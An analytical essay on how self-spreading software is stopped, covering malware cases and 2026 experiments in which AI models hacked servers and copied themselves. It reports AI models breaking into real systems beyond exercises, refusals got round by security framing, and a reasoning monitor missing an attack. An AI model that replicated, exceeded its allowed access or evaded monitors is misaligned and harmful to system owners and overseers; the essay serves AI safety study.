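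In September 2026 a worm spread through npm and PyPI, the Python package registry, at the same time. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, reports that the worm started when somebody ran the code, so blocking installation scripts would not have protected programmers. Both registries had to act, because an infected machine with credentials for both could keep the worm spreading in one while the other cleaned up. Woollacott reported that the old Shai-Hulud payload, which reappeared that month, also got past npm's malware scanning.

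The Tensorlake worm, a Shai-Hulud variant, made it dangerous to revoke stolen credentials, one of the usual defences. It appeared on 8 October 2026 in version 0.5.144 of the official tensorlake package on npm, which has since removed that version. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that the worm left a monitoring program on each infected machine, which deleted the user's home directory if anyone revoked the GitHub credential the worm had stolen. *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (Antipov, 2026) also reports that revoking the stolen key could trigger the deletion of files.

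The usual advice after a credential theft is to revoke the credential and then clean the machine. With this worm, owners had to find and disable the monitoring program first, which left the thief with a working credential for longer. A company that could revoke thousands of credentials at once would also face a dilemma, since doing so would cut off the worm but might destroy files on machines whose owners had no warning.

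### Permission to act on other people's machines

Sekoia could have deleted PlugX from every machine that contacted its server, but decided not to because of the legal problems a private company could face for deleting software from strangers' computers. In the US, for example, it is a crime to send a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. The definition of damage in the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* includes "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program". Malware is a program, so read literally, this covers deleting it. A prosecutor would have little reason to charge someone for that, but Sekoia would have been relying on prosecutors in more than 170 countries not to do so.

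There are good arguments for letting researchers act anyway. Most owners don't know that their machines are infected, so waiting for each owner's consent would leave most machines infected. Leaving a botnet alone is also risky. Aimé and Meslay stress that somebody else can take over an abandoned one, and anyone with $7 could have bought the PlugX address before Sekoia did. The FBI tested the self-delete command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions.

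One argument against intervening is that no test covers every machine, and a mistake sent to 100,000 computers is hard to undo. The stronger PlugX clean-up changed people's files, and the Mozi update closed ports on their devices. Deleting malware quietly can also leave victims worse informed. The hospital network infected with Coreflood investigated what it had lost because the FBI told it about the infection. If a stranger had deleted the program, the hospital network might never have known that anyone had stolen its data. This objection is strong for spying tools such as PlugX but much weaker for a worm that is about to wipe a disk.

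Those who did act relied on quite different kinds of permission:

| Case | Who could apply the stop | What allowed them to | How far it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, 2020 | Any administrator with the EmoCrash script | They were responsible for the machines | Their own machines |
| Coreflood, 2011 | US government | A court order in a civil case against 13 unnamed defendants | Computers in the United States |
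| Emotet, 2021 | Police with access to its servers | Criminal procedure in the countries involved | Infected machines worldwide that fetched the update |
| PlugX, 2024 | Sekoia, under French supervision | Approval from each country's authorities | Chosen networks in ten countries |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | FBI, through the server in France | Nine search warrants | Computers in the United States |
| Mozi, 2023 | Whoever held the private key | Unknown | Devices that accepted the update |
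| npm worms, 2025–26 | npm's owner | It runs the registry | Packages and credentials, but not installed copies |

US practice changed a good deal between Coreflood and PlugX. In 2011 the government only stopped Coreflood from running, and owners could opt out. It planned to uninstall the program only for identified victims who consented in writing. In the January 2021 Emotet operation, the US Department of Justice still limited its own part, and Malwarebytes pointed to its statement that foreign agents, not the FBI, had replaced the file. But in April 2021, SearchSecurity notes, the FBI removed hackers' tools from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers without their owners' consent.

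By 2024 the FBI was deleting PlugX from computers before telling their owners. Its warrants rested on a rule that lets one judge authorise remote searches when a crime has damaged computers in at least five federal court districts. The FBI treated the malware as evidence to seize, and the deletion as part of the seizure. Each warrant lasted 14 days. The FBI asked to delay telling owners until 11 January 2025 because publicity could have prompted the hackers to change the malware during the clean-up.

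Germany's BKA also presented its Emotet operation as a seizure of evidence. That explains why the police redirected infected machines to their own server better than it explains why they uninstalled the malware. Malwarebytes, quoted by SearchSecurity, called sending code through a botnet a "thorny topic" because of the legal consequences, even when the intentions are good.

A court's permission also applies only in its own country, but a command server's reply works on infected machines in any country. Coreflood's substitute servers received requests from infected machines around the world and left the malware running on the foreign ones. For PlugX, Sekoia asked each government to list the networks it was willing to have cleaned, because some computers connect to the internet through another country.

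Hutchins avoided most of these problems because he only answered requests at a domain he owned and sent no commands to anyone's machine. Registries are in a similar position because they remove packages from their own service, which requires no warrant. The administrators who used EmoCrash were protecting machines they managed.

Getting permission to act on strangers' machines has usually taken much longer. Sekoia took over the PlugX address in September 2023 and reported in April 2024 that it could delete the worm. The French clean-up began that July, and the first US warrant followed in late August. That delay may be tolerable for a spying tool that has been circulating for four years, but not for a worm as fast as WannaCry or Slammer.

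## Which stops would remain for self-replicating AI

Slammer was 376 bytes long and could run on any vulnerable server. A language model that copied itself would need much more on each new machine. It would need its weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), software to run them, a harness (a program that lets the model carry out commands) and a prompt containing its instructions. The machine would also have to be powerful enough to run all this. Outsiders might be able to cut off some of these things, but a model can also look for a new way in when somebody closes the old one, which none of the worms in the earlier cases could do.

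### Three experiments in 2026

Three teams tested how much of this current models could do, on machines that the researchers controlled.

The system most like a traditional worm came from a group led by the University of Toronto. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built it around an open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run. It spreads like this:

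1. On an infected machine with a graphics processor (GPU), the worm runs the model.
2. The model examines other machines on the network and works out an attack for each one, using known flaws that nobody has patched, faulty settings or reused passwords.
3. The worm copies itself across. If the new machine is too weak to run the model, as a camera would be, the copy there sends its questions to an infected machine that can.

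The worm's task was to spread through an isolated virtual network of Linux, Windows and smaller connected devices that had weaknesses common in companies. It reached half the network in about five days. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a success rate of roughly 37% for a full attack. Every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and say that even basic division of the network would have limited the worm substantially. They gave the worm no means of hiding. Their safeguard was the network's isolation, which the software running the virtual machines enforced. They have not published the code or named the model.

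The nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether a model could break into a server and set up a working copy there, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The prompt told the model to do this and named the target. Each target had one easy flaw, no defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The table shows how often the model succeeded, excluding runs in which it refused the task.

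| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead. Only the Qwen models copied themselves.

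The researchers then started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made one in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. The researchers had rented all four machines and set up each one to lead to the next target, and they ended the test after the third copy. If each step succeeded a third of the time, as in the earlier runs, three in a row would happen about once in 27 tries. The test shows that such a chain is possible but gives little evidence of how often one would succeed.

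An outbreak could still grow at these rates. A copy that succeeds in a third of its attacks has a reproduction number above 1 if it can attack more than three suitable machines. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in practice would be finding such machines, since few servers on the internet have both a large enough GPU and a flaw that these models can exploit.

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested cheap household devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) could get a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. According to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, the split model produced 0.39 tokens a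 second. A token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word.

The experiment closest to a worm used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, behind a firewall. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the worm had to find the other machines, copy itself over and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not complete the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

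The devices required no login, so Anthropic's researchers treat the result as an upper bound. Saxton quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, was harsher, objecting that the researchers' own software launched the models, that the prompt told them to spread, and that the test was "engineered to succeed".

Another limitation is that GLM-5.2 was spreading a different model, one with 8 billion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. GLM-5.2 is too large for a TV box, so it presumably ran on a server elsewhere. If so, the worm in this test did have a central server that somebody could shut off.

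Kurtzer's point about the prompt matters less if the worry is a criminal releasing an AI worm, because the criminal will tell it to spread. The prompt leaves a serious gap if the worry is a model that starts copying itself on its own initiative. Air and colleagues say they measured only whether models can replicate, and cite the UK AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by the end of 2025.

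### Patching and filtering

WannaCry got in through one flaw, so a machine without that flaw was safe from it. Nicolas Papernot, one of the leaders of the Toronto work, and his co-authors argue that patching is a weaker defence against their worm because it can switch to another weakness.

Suppose there are ten common weaknesses, and each exists on 20% of machines, independently of the others. A worm that uses only one of them can attack 20% of machines, and patching that weakness everywhere stops it. A worm that can use any of the ten can attack 89% of machines, and patching one weakness everywhere reduces that share only to 87%. If each copy would infect three others when every machine is vulnerable, the outbreak dies out once fewer than a third of machines are open to attack. If owners reduced all ten weaknesses equally, they would have to cut each from 20% of machines to under 4%.

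The example exaggerates somewhat, since real weaknesses cluster on badly maintained machines. Patching also still protects the machines that get it. The Toronto worm relied on flaws that were already public, and many of its attacks failed. But owners would have to fix many weaknesses at once, and quickly, because the worm could exploit a newly published flaw within hours.

The best reply to Papernot is that AI worms have so far been slow. Slammer infected most of its victims in ten minutes, while the Toronto worm needed days because each target took hundreds of requests to the model. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to take days to double. A worm that doubled every three days would take about nine weeks to grow from one device to two million. One reason for the delay is that the TV boxes run models slowly. If an attack takes 300 requests and the model writes 500 tokens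 for each, 15 boxes that together produce 0.39 tokens a second need about four and a half days to attack one target. On powerful GPUs the delay mostly disappears, and Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes each.

Copying a model is also easy to notice, because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic, according to security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would take more than two and a half hours to copy at 100 megabits a second.

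Air and colleagues agree that defenders could detect such a copy in principle. They reply that large transfers and new model servers are routine in companies that work with AI, that their copies moved the files in several different ways, and that companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder. The objection also depends on the model's size. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes, roughly as much as a film. The objection is strong for the large models, which were best at replicating, and will weaken if small ones catch up.

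Port filtering, which relieved networks during Slammer, would probably help less against an AI worm. Such a worm can use the ordinary channels for remote login and file transfer, which administrators can't block everywhere without locking themselves out. Dividing a network so that each machine can reach only a few others doesn't require knowing which attack comes next.

### Registries, command servers and flaws in the code

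Sites that host open-weight models are roughly comparable to the registries that removed infected packages during the npm outbreaks. In most of Palisade's successful runs, the model copied the weights directly from the machine it was on. In some, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, the largest such site, without any suggestion from the researchers. Hugging Face could refuse those downloads, but that would also inconvenience legitimate users and wouldn't stop models that copy their weights directly from one machine to another.

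Police took over Emotet's command servers, but an AI copy with its own weights and prompt has no such server. The Toronto worm has a partial equivalent, because its copies on weak machines depend on infected machines with GPUs. Defenders who found and disconnected the GPU machines would leave the other copies unable to plan new attacks, at least until those copies reached another GPU.

Flaws in the software are harder to judge. A harness is an ordinary program and could have a bug that defenders can exploit. But Palisade's copies set up their machines differently each time, so an exploit that worked on one might fail on the next. Every copy has the same weights, so they should share weaknesses in how they respond to text.

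A copy of the model may refuse to attack a target, which ends its branch of the outbreak. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 attempts at the first target, none of 114 at the second and 327 of 421 at the third. Refusals are not a reliable stop, because Air and colleagues could get around them by presenting the task as a security exercise, and anyone with the weights can train them away. Defenders could also plant text on decoy machines to persuade a copy to stop, though that might work only until somebody changed the prompt.

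A creator could write a kill switch into the prompt, such as an instruction to stop if a certain address responds. In Palisade's chain, each copy passed on the original prompt, but other designs would let the prompt change. Nolan reports that small models in Anthropic's tests could leave notes for later copies. First-generation copies set up a model 45% of the time, and the best of the later generations reached 84%. A worm that rewrites its own instructions could also lose its kill switch. Somebody had to edit the WannaCry file by hand to remove its check.

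The remaining way to stop an AI worm is for owners to clean their machines. Deleting its files should remove it like any other worm, but the owner has to know it is there, and few people monitor a TV box. 华尔街见闻 reports that Kimwolf, a botnet mostly of such boxes and cheap routers, once had more than two million devices. Anthropic's researchers calculated that this many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model at once and together produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 high-end GPUs. At the measured 0.39 tokens a second per copy, the total would be only 52,000 tokens a second, so the estimate must assume somewhat faster devices.

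The network would have the computing power of forty GPUs, equivalent to a small data centre, but spread across millions of homes. Each box in a group holds only part of the model, so unplugging one should stop its group unless another box has the same part. The rest of the network would keep running.

### Companies that supply the model or the computer

AI does add some places where an outsider could step in. Many agents don't run a model themselves but send each request to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which can refuse to answer. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, points out that agents built with frameworks like OpenClaw consist of small text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent could spread without copying any model weights, and its files would be more than two million times smaller than Qwen3.5-122B's. Its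 small size would make it much harder to spot on a network, but it would depend on whoever supplies the model.

A provider could halt many copies of such an agent at once by closing the accounts that they use. This is closer to a kill switch than anything defenders had against Slammer. It has three weak points:

- The provider has to recognise the agent's requests among those of its ordinary customers.
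- Copies that use stolen accounts may be hard to cut off without also cutting off the accounts' owners.
- The agent may be able to switch to another provider or to an open-weight model on a machine that it controls.

A provider also cannot stop copies of a different model that its hosted model has installed. When Claude Opus 4.6 set up Qwen3.5-122B in Palisade's tests, Anthropic could have blocked further requests to Claude, but the Qwen copies already running would have been unaffected. Guan and colleagues say that vendors' controls are likewise irrelevant to their worm because it never contacts a vendor.

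Cloud companies can switch off the computers they rent out, but not other devices such as TV boxes. Air and colleagues put the price of a single GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy that rented its own machine would need money and an account. The cloud company could shut that copy down quickly once somebody reported it. If the copy had broken into a customer's machine, switching that machine off would also interrupt the customer's work.

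### Models that acted on real systems

AI companies have the most control over a model when it runs on their own computers. Several incidents in 2026 showed that this control helps only if somebody notices the problem.

Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it available. In the most serious case, registration checks delayed Claude Mythos 5 but did not stop it. The model needed a phone number to register an email address, and when it failed to find money to pay for one, it found a free email service. It then uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

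These runs were not outbreaks, since each involved a single instance of the model, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. They are still informative about stopping, because they ended in different ways after roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An internal research model stopped its attack once it worked out that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, could not, and went on to break into other organisations' systems.

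Nobody noticed the first three incidents until Anthropic reviewed its records, according to ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*. An incident at OpenAI had prompted the review. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed the three incidents on 30 July. The search missed the January case involving Opus 4.6, which the company began to uncover only in August. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) reports that the company slowed its testing afterwards.

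Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch and block this kind of behaviour. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was happening.

A developer that took several minutes to halt a model could still stop copies like Palisade's, which each needed at least half an hour. But the developer has to notice the problem first, and Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for much longer than that. A developer can halt only the jobs on its own computers. If a model had copied its weights to another company's server, stopping the original would leave the copy running, much as the US government's stop command for Coreflood left foreign machines infected.

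### Last-resort options

If an AI system had spread widely and none of these measures worked, governments might consider much more drastic ones. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND examined three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): shutting down the internet worldwide, setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and sending out specialised AI systems to fight the rogue one. He concluded that the existing options might well fail and would carry great risks.

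A global internet shutdown would stop copying between distant machines but would not remove any copies. They could keep spreading inside local networks and resume spreading between them when the connection came back. Defenders would also lose their main way of distributing fixes, as the sites that disconnected during the Morris worm did. Governments would have to agree to the shutdown and maintain it until owners had cleaned enough machines, while hospitals, banks and food suppliers went without the internet.

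An electromagnetic pulse might destroy copies of the AI, but also the equipment that people depend on across a very large area. To be sure of destroying every copy, governments would have to know where they all were or damage electronics nearly everywhere. If the AI had spread across household devices in many countries, the pulses could easily do more harm than the AI.

Sending out other AI systems to stop the rogue one would do less damage if it worked. Import AI suggests having defensive agents patrol the internet like white blood cells. They would have to find and enter infected machines faster than the rogue system spread, and they would face the same legal trouble as Sekoia did with PlugX because they would be changing software on strangers' computers. If they could copy themselves, they would also need a reliable recall mechanism, and on the open internet they could not count on the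 conditions that let Shoch and Hupp's stop packet work.

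## Whose ability to stop the software should count

People could still technically stop a worm that only a worldwide internet shutdown would halt. Whether that worm is out of control depends on whose ability to stop it counts and how drastic the measures may be. Official definitions of AI loss of control differ on both points and rarely include any discussion of the choice.

### Whom the published definitions name

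The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as AI running "outside of anyone's control" with "no clear path to regaining control". "Anyone" includes police, rival companies and researchers like Hutchins, so an AI system that its developer can't stop doesn't meet this definition if one of them can stop it.

The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), keeps "anyone's" but requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The change matters for cases like WannaCry. On the morning of 12 May 2017 there was no clear path to stopping the worm, because nobody seems to have known what its domain check did. But stopping it was neither impossible nor costly, since the domain cost £8.50. A similar AI system would have fitted the 2025 wording but not the 2026 wording. The 2026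 edition also mentions outsiders directly, since a system could cause a loss of control only by keeping "deployers and other actors" from taking countermeasures. Some months later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still used "no clear path".

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models is a set of commitments that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code, in *AI Act Documents*, describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without specifying which humans. If it means all humans, control isn't lost as long as an outsider can stop the model, but if it means the company and its users, only their ability counts.

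The word "reliably" makes the Code's definition very broad. Stix and colleagues point out that it could cover a coding agent that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing, although regaining control was simple. They doubt that the drafters meant this, because the Code deals with risks that significantly affect the whole EU market. Read literally, the definition also covers every open-weight model, even if nothing has gone wrong, because once a company has published a model's weights, neither the company nor anybody else can shut down all the copies.

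*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines loss of control as the point when the "human operator" can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes", whether or not outsiders can. The outcomes must also be unwanted, so a criminal whose worm spreads as planned has not lost control.

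They introduce the idea with a line from Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an apprentice brings objects to life with his master's spells and can't make them stop. The apprentice has lost control as the operator, but the master, who created the spells, can stop the objects as soon as he comes home. Their scale of warning levels is broader than their definition. Its top level covers cases where corrective measures don't work and few options for containment remain, and it doesn't mention the operator.

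California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", normally within 15 days. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists no definition of loss of control. The closest phrase, "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user", is in the definition of catastrophic risk. Developers and users are both insiders, and the "or" leaves it unclear whether a model evades control when it obeys a criminal user whom the developer can't stop. Lawmakers had also narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. An AI worm that spread to a million computers without injuring anybody would therefore not count as a loss of control incident under the bill, regardless of who could stop it.

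The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal has another gap. Stix and colleagues quote its definition of loss of control, which mostly lists ways a system can depart from what its "human designers or operators" intended. WannaCry spread and encrypted files as its creators intended. An AI worm that also did what its makers intended would hardly fit the list, even if nobody could stop it.

These definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. SB 53 and the EU Code put duties on developers, so it makes sense for them to focus on what a developer can do with its own model. The international report is about harm to humanity, which an outsider can prevent as well as a developer can. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the report's 2026 wording but notes that there is still no generally agreed definition.

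*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that there is no single answer to who is in control, because people have different goals and means, so control is always relative to who has it and at what level. In August 2018 Kryptos Logic still held the domain that stopped the original WannaCry, while TSMC couldn't stop a variant inside its own factories. A hospital that disconnected its computers on 12 May 2017 controlled its own network but had no influence on the outbreak.

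A forecaster therefore has to specify who is supposed to control what. The four tests below all concern control of the whole outbreak, and differ mainly in whose ability to stop it counts and how anyone could tell whether they had it.

### The creator test

Under the creator test, software is out of control when the people who released it can no longer stop it. This fits the word "loss" well, because people can lose only what they once had, and creators control a program until they release it. The test is therefore unaffected by the argument some writers make, mentioned by Chin and colleagues, that humanity can't lose control of AI because it never had any. The test is also useful before anything goes wrong, because an engineer can often tell from the code whether it has a recall mechanism.

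Under the creator test, software is under control as long as its creators can stop it, but malware authors usually want their software to spread. WannaCry's creators could have registered the kill-switch domain at any time on the morning of 12 May, so the test counts the worm as under control while hospitals were turning patients away. It dates the loss of control to 15:03 UTC, when Hutchins stopped the worm by registering the domain and the creators could no longer use it.

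One way to fix the test is to require that the creators want to stop the software, much as the Institute for Security and Technology's definition requires unwanted outcomes. The Morris worm meets this version because Robert Morris wanted a worm that nobody would notice, but it crashed computers around the country and he had no way to reach the copies. For Slammer, the answer would depend on what its unidentified creator wanted in January 2003.

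The added condition also excludes some of the most worrying AI cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people could deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think less human control would be a good thing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that people could cause a loss of control by choosing to release highly agentic AI systems. Someone who did this on purpose would be getting what they wanted, so requiring the creator to regret the release would exclude any AI worm whose maker was proud of it.

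It can also be hard to say who the creator is. Suppose a criminal used Anthropic's Claude to install copies of Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on other people's servers, as Palisade Research did on its own servers. Anthropic could cut off Claude but not the copies of Qwen, and Alibaba could do nothing. The criminal might have put a stop instruction in the prompt. The creator test has to apply to the criminal, who released the software, but a journalist or a regulator would probably ask Anthropic first.

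The creator test works best for questions about a named company's own systems. For example, forecasters could reasonably ask whether OpenAI could still recall a model that had copied itself elsewhere, and the answer would not change if an outsider stopped the model.

### The anyone test and the price of a stop

Under the anyone test, software is out of control only when nobody can stop it. This fits the harm better, because a hospital whose files survived on 12 May benefited as much from Hutchins's registration as it would have if WannaCry's creators had stopped the software themselves.

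With enough money and disruption, people can end almost any outbreak. If every owner had unplugged every server in January 2003, Slammer would have disappeared within minutes, because it existed only in memory. Governments could in principle cut off the internet until owners had cleaned their machines. If "out of control" meant that nobody could stop the software, practically nothing would qualify, short of a system that could defeat everybody on Earth.

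Researchers use "loss of control" more broadly than the strict anyone test does. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on AI risk and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to put a cost on. In eight of them, people could eventually contain the damage, at great expense. The other four ended in human extinction, and the strict anyone test would count only those. One definition they quote, from the Gladstone Action Plan, comes close to that test, describing a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

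The usual reply is that a stop counts only if people can use it at an acceptable cost. The 2026 edition of the international report takes this view by counting as loss of control cases in which regaining it is "extremely costly". Gruetzemacher bases a plan for emergencies on whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Governments need a plan for responding to the first kind of case. No response will help in the second, so they can only prepare in advance, for instance by making sure that humans can physically shut down the energy supply. Such preparation could turn an impossible case into a costly one.

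The most severe of the three classes of response in his plan includes shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic collateral damage to avoid something worse. Under the strict anyone test, an AI system that people could stop only in this way would still count as under control.

The limit on what a stop may cost should be fixed in advance. If it depends on the damage the stop would prevent, a worm can go from out of control to under control just by becoming more dangerous. Suppose a worm does $200 million of damage a day and would run for another 50 days, for a total of $10 billion. If the only way to stop it costs $100 billion, the stop isn't worth using, so the worm counts as out of control. If its operators then change the payload and the damage rises to $5 billion a day, or $250 billion over 50 days, the same stop is worth using and the worm counts as under control, although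 nobody has any new way of stopping it.

Stopping malware can take time as well as money. Slammer infected most of its victims in ten minutes, so a stop that took an hour would have come too late to limit its spread. Legal obstacles also cause delays. Sekoia had the technical means to delete many copies of PlugX months before governments agreed to it, but the date of agreement is more useful for estimating harm because the copies kept running until then.

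"Anyone" could also mean one person acting alone or everybody acting together. The owners of vulnerable machines could together have prevented WannaCry by installing a patch that Microsoft had published two months earlier, but no one person could have installed it for them all. Chin and colleagues remark that a loose community, such as researchers in a common field, can hold control if its members share aims and rules. The network operators who blocked Slammer's port within an hour were such a community, but the world's Windows users are not, so it seems fair to leave out stops that would need all of them.

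### Persistence as a matter of degree

One could grade how hard an outbreak is to stop instead of applying a yes-or-no test. Stix and colleagues call this persistence and divide it into two parts: how hard it is to keep the AI system from doing further harm, and how hard it is to interrupt a harmful process it has already started. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones up again. At Xerox, Shoch and Hupp's stop packet ended the worm but did not undo the crashes of a hundred machines.

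Harm that continues after the software is stopped matters more for AI than it did for most worms. If self-copying AI systems spread a false rumour that started a run on a bank, deleting every copy would not end the run. All four tests in this section cover only stopping the software. A question about total harm would also need to cover the harm that continues afterwards.

Stix and colleagues did not measure persistence directly, because the scenarios they found rarely had enough detail. They used the estimated economic damage of each scenario for both its severity and its persistence, reasoning that harm that is harder to interrupt lasts longer and costs more. They give each scenario a score from 0 to 100, where $1 of damage scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100:

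score = 100 × log(damage in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

WannaCry shows how badly economic damage can mislead as a measure of control, because an outbreak that does great damage can be cheap to stop. If WannaCry's damage came to $4 billion, it would score about 65 for persistence, just above the 62 at which Stix and colleagues' category of events that are difficult but possible to contain begins. But the domain that stopped it cost about $11, which would score 7 on the same scale. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic damage may not be the best measure.

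### The known-means test

Under the known-means test, software is out of control while nobody knows a way to stop it. WannaCry was therefore out of control from its first appearance that morning until somebody understood the domain check early that evening.

The known-means test handles hindsight better than the anyone test. We now know that WannaCry was easy to stop, but on the morning of 12 May nobody knew about its kill switch, so the switch was useless. An observer applying the known-means test needs to find out only what people know, whereas every verdict under the anyone test stays open because there may be a switch that nobody has discovered.

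Chin and colleagues also don't count success as control if it comes from chance alone, just as a lottery winner does not control the draw. Hutchins registered the domain to count victims and was surprised when this stopped the worm. By Chin and colleagues' standard, he probably gained control that evening, once he had run the worm with and without the connection and knew he had to keep the server online.

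Luck arguably played a smaller part, because researchers registered malware domains so routinely that if Hutchins hadn't registered WannaCry's, someone else probably would have within hours or days. That would have stopped the worm whether or not anyone understood why. But defenders didn't know beforehand that this routine would work, and it would have done nothing against Slammer, so it seems better to say that they had good habits and were lucky in the worm they faced.

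The known-means test gives its oddest result for WannaCry. The kill-switch domain began stopping new copies at 15:03, but nobody knew this for about three hours. Under a literal reading of the test, the worm was still out of control during those hours, even though it had been halted. The simplest fix is to count a means as known once somebody is using it, even by accident.

Patches are a more serious problem. Microsoft released patches for WannaCry and Slammer before either worm appeared, and each patch would have stopped its worm if every owner had installed it. If a patch counts as a known means of stopping a worm, neither worm was ever out of control. A means should therefore count only if it would work across the whole outbreak with as many people using it as could realistically be expected to.

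It also matters who knows how to stop the software. If WannaCry's creators meant the domain check as a way to stop the worm, they knew all morning how to do it and chose not to. Defenders can also keep a method secret, as they did with EmoCrash, so a forecaster can't rely on public reports alone.

Knowing how to stop malware can be useless even when the person who knows is willing to share it. Robert Morris's instructions for fighting his own worm took two days to reach MIT. The knowledge therefore has to be with people who can act on it. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Knowing how to stop the software covers only the decision. Network operators took up to an hour to complete this loop for Slammer. By then they knew what to block, but the worm had finished spreading 50 minutes earlier.

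### The outcome test

Under the outcome test, software is out of control when it keeps spreading past a stated size or time despite attempts to stop it. The test can be applied without finding out what the creators could do or what researchers knew. It does require counting infected machines, which is hard, but the count concerns events that have already happened.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method from safety engineering to AI. The method was developed for industries where accidents kill people. Controllers must keep a system within limits, called safety constraints, and they have lost control when it operates outside them. This works well for a chemical plant, where the people responsible set the limits before they start the machinery. Nobody sets such limits for a criminal's worm,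 so the person writing the question has to make them up, and the answer depends on which limits they choose.

WannaCry had probably infected more than 100,000 machines before Hutchins registered the domain, since Kryptos Logic estimated a few hundred thousand. If the threshold for losing control is 100,000 machines, WannaCry was out of control within hours. If the threshold is 30 more days of spread, it wasn't out of control on the day it did its damage, but it probably was by mid-June, when almost every new copy that could reach the domain exited without doing harm.

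The main objection is that malware can spread widely and still be under someone's control. Coreflood would have passed almost any threshold for spread, yet the criminals who ran it held the command servers and could have switched it off on any day.

The word "attempts" is also a problem, because we can't judge whether control was lost if nobody tried to stop the software. The PlugX worm spread for years after 2020 before anybody tried to clean it up across whole countries. For Emotet, the answer depends on which attempt we measure from. EmoCrash went out in February 2020, and Emotet was still infecting machines that August. The police operation of January 2021 stopped it for months.

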